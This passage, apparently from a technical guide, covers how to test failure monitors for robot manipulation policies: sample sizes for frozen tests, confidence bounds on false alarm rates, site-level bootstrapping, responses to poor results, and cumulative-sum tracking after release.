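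Huang and colleagues applied ActProbe to a second policy without retraining, again in simulation. Their real-robot check used 12 recorded rollouts of two unseen tasks, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 74 percent.

Tests on another robot are rarer. *FailSafe* (2025) took a model that had learned to correct failures on a Franka arm and used it on an xArm 6. Success at stacking a cube rose from 56 to 76 percent. This increase shows that the corrections helped, but it doesn't measure the rates of missed failures and false alarms.

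External data can also expose problems with the labels. *FailBench* (2026) compares thirteen failure detectors across several data sources and warns that most benchmarks cover one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. If the failures come from a standard procedure for making rollouts fail, a detector can score well by recognising traces of that procedure.

An arXiv search in December 2026 found no test of a manipulation monitor on real-robot logs from later months or another site. Companies that operate robots may have run such tests without publishing them.

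The closest substitute is a study in which Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 runs recorded on real SO-101 arms. They fitted a monitor on ten runs of one task, froze it, and then switched to another task without warning. Across four VLAs, the average AUROC within a task fell from 0.62 to 0.536, barely above chance. Each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so the switch changed the task and the policy at once, and the study can't separate their effects. A monitor fitted on only ten runs also fails easily when conditions change. The team arranged the recorded runs into sequences, so the study doesn't test the monitor over months of actual use.

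### How many rollouts a test needs

At a failure rate of 5 percent, a team needs about 2,000 rollouts on average to collect 100 failures, and about 2,350 to be 95 percent sure of collecting at least 100. At 60 rollouts an hour, 2,000 take 33 hours. If the monitor catches 85 of the 100 failures, the exact 95 percent interval for its TPR runs from 0.76 to 0.91. If it catches 17 of 20, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.97.

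Making the task harder produces failures faster, but they may differ from the ones that occur in normal use. A team can use rollouts of the harder task to look for weaknesses, but it still needs ordinary rollouts to estimate error rates in normal use.

Successes are easier to collect than failures, but confirming a low FPR takes many of them. If a monitor raises no alarms in *n* successes, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its FPR is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 60 successes, the bound is 4.9 percent. With a TPR of 0.85 and a failure rate of 5 percent, an FPR that high would make just over half of the alarms false. Showing that the FPR is below 1 percent takes about 300 successes with no false alarms.

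These figures assume independent rollouts. Rollouts from one site share cameras, lighting and operators, so they tend to have similar error rates. Suppose 1,900 successes come equally from ten sites, with an average FPR of 10 percent. If the rollouts were independent, the interval would be about ±1.3 points. If the true rate varies between sites with a standard deviation of 7 points, the interval for the average over all such sites is about ±5 points, and thousands more rollouts at the same ten sites would hardly narrow it.

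Resampling, also called bootstrapping, can produce such intervals without a formula. The analyst draws ten sites at random with replacement, so one site may appear twice and another not at all. The analyst then computes the FPR from all the rollouts from those sites, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

What to draw depends on the claim:

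- For new rollouts of the same tasks, draw whole rollouts within each task.
- For new tasks, draw whole tasks with all their rollouts.
- For new sites, draw whole sites.

Single steps are never the right unit for resampling, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. With only two sites, half of the draws would contain the same site twice, so reporting each site separately is better. Mahato and Ren, whose own test shared starting states with training, recommend resampling whole episodes and running separate tests for new seeds, tasks and shifts.

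In the first frozen test, Li and colleagues resampled starting configurations, so the interval allowed for other layouts. In the second, they resampled episodes within the 24 fixed configurations of each task, which gives a narrower interval that applies only to those configurations.

The choice of calibration rollouts also adds uncertainty. When Li and colleagues resampled those rollouts as well, the median width of the intervals for balanced accuracy rose from 0.186 to 0.269 across 83 combinations of a Sentinel data set and a version of Sentinel's plan-consistency score. An interval that treats the threshold as fixed is correct for one installed monitor, but it is too narrow for the method that produced the monitor, because that method can set a different threshold when given different calibration rollouts.

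### What to do after a poor result

The right response depends on which part of the monitor has failed. Before the test, the team should choose a response to each kind of failure and set limits for each measure.

| Result on the frozen test | Response |
|---|---|
| Error rates are within the limits, allowing for chance | Keep the monitor unchanged |
| Ranking holds, but there are too many or too few alarms | Move the threshold |
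| Ranking holds, but the stated risks are wrong | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| Failures no longer rank above successes | Refit the monitor |

Keeping the monitor unchanged is often correct even when its test results look disappointing. If the true FPR is 5 percent, a test with 60 successful runs will produce five or more false alarms 18 percent of the time. Moving the threshold after every such result would mostly be a response to noise.

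The team should check the monitor's ranking by computing the AUROC between failures and successes of the same task at the same elapsed time. If this AUROC has not fallen, the team can reset the threshold for the desired false alarm rate using only new successes, though the TPR will also change. Recalibration also requires labelled failures, unless the team has good evidence of label shift and can use the odds correction.

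If a monitor's scores no longer separate failures from successes, changing the threshold won't help, because the order of the scores stays the same. Refitting can help, but refitting on a few recent rollouts may be worse than leaving the monitor frozen. In six simulated test suites, Jadhav and colleagues refitted the whole monitor on recent rollouts whenever a statistical test detected changed inputs. The refitted monitor ranked failures worse than the frozen one in all six.

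Their own method refits only the network's last layer after each rollout, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. It beat the frozen monitor in four of the five suites they had not used to design it. On the real SO-101 runs, where the policy had also changed, all three monitors were weak, with an average AUROC of 0.536 for the frozen monitor, 0.613 for a full refit given the time of the switch, and 0.656 for the last-layer refit.

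Once a team uses a test set to move the threshold, recalibrate or refit, that set becomes building data, and the revised monitor needs new rollouts for its own frozen test. For example, if the team moves the threshold until 5 percent of the test successes raise an alarm, the FPR on those successes will be 5 percent by construction. The team also needs new rollouts if it picks one of the four responses by trying them all on the test set.

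### Tracking error rates after release

A frozen test measures the monitor's performance only during the weeks in which it ran, so the team should keep measuring afterwards. Checking each week whether the FPR differs significantly from its old value is a poor way to do this, because with a 5 percent error rate per check, a year of weekly checks has a 93 percent chance of at least one false signal even if nothing changes.

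A cumulative sum chart handles repeated checks better. Suppose the FPR was 10 percent and the team wants to know if it doubles. Each success with an alarm adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 to a running total, and each success without one adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. The total never goes below zero. If the team investigates when it reaches 6.9, false signals come on average at least 1,000 successes apart. Detecting a real doubling would take about 150 successes, or less than three hours at 60 rollouts an hour.

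A drop in TPR takes much longer to detect. With the same limit, detecting a fall from 0.85 to 0.70 takes about 100 failures, or about 2,000 rollouts at a 5 percent failure rate. A team with a new policy version shouldn't wait for the chart, because it already knows that something has changed and can run a new frozen test before release.

Jadhav and colleagues adjust the threshold automatically. After each successful rollout, it rises a little if there was an alarm and falls a little if there was not:

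new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (*a* − 0.10),

where *a* is 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, and 0.10 is the target FPR. After *N* successes, the overall FPR is guaranteed to be within 21/*N* of the target. That is useless after 100 successes and about 2 points after 1,000. The guarantee also covers only the whole period, so a month with too many false alarms can offset a month with too few, and it does not limit missed failures.

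A team can still fairly test a monitor that keeps changing if they freeze the updating rule and record each rollout's score before using its outcome, as Jadhav and colleagues did.

Their updating rule needs data on successful rollouts that had an alarm, which a replay of old logs provides. If a live monitor's alarms stop the robot, no rollout with an alarm ends in success. The threshold then falls by 0.005 after every success and never rises, so 100 successes would lower it from 0.8 to 0.3 and false alarms would multiply. Both the chart and the updating rule therefore require running the monitor silently or withholding a random share of its alarms.
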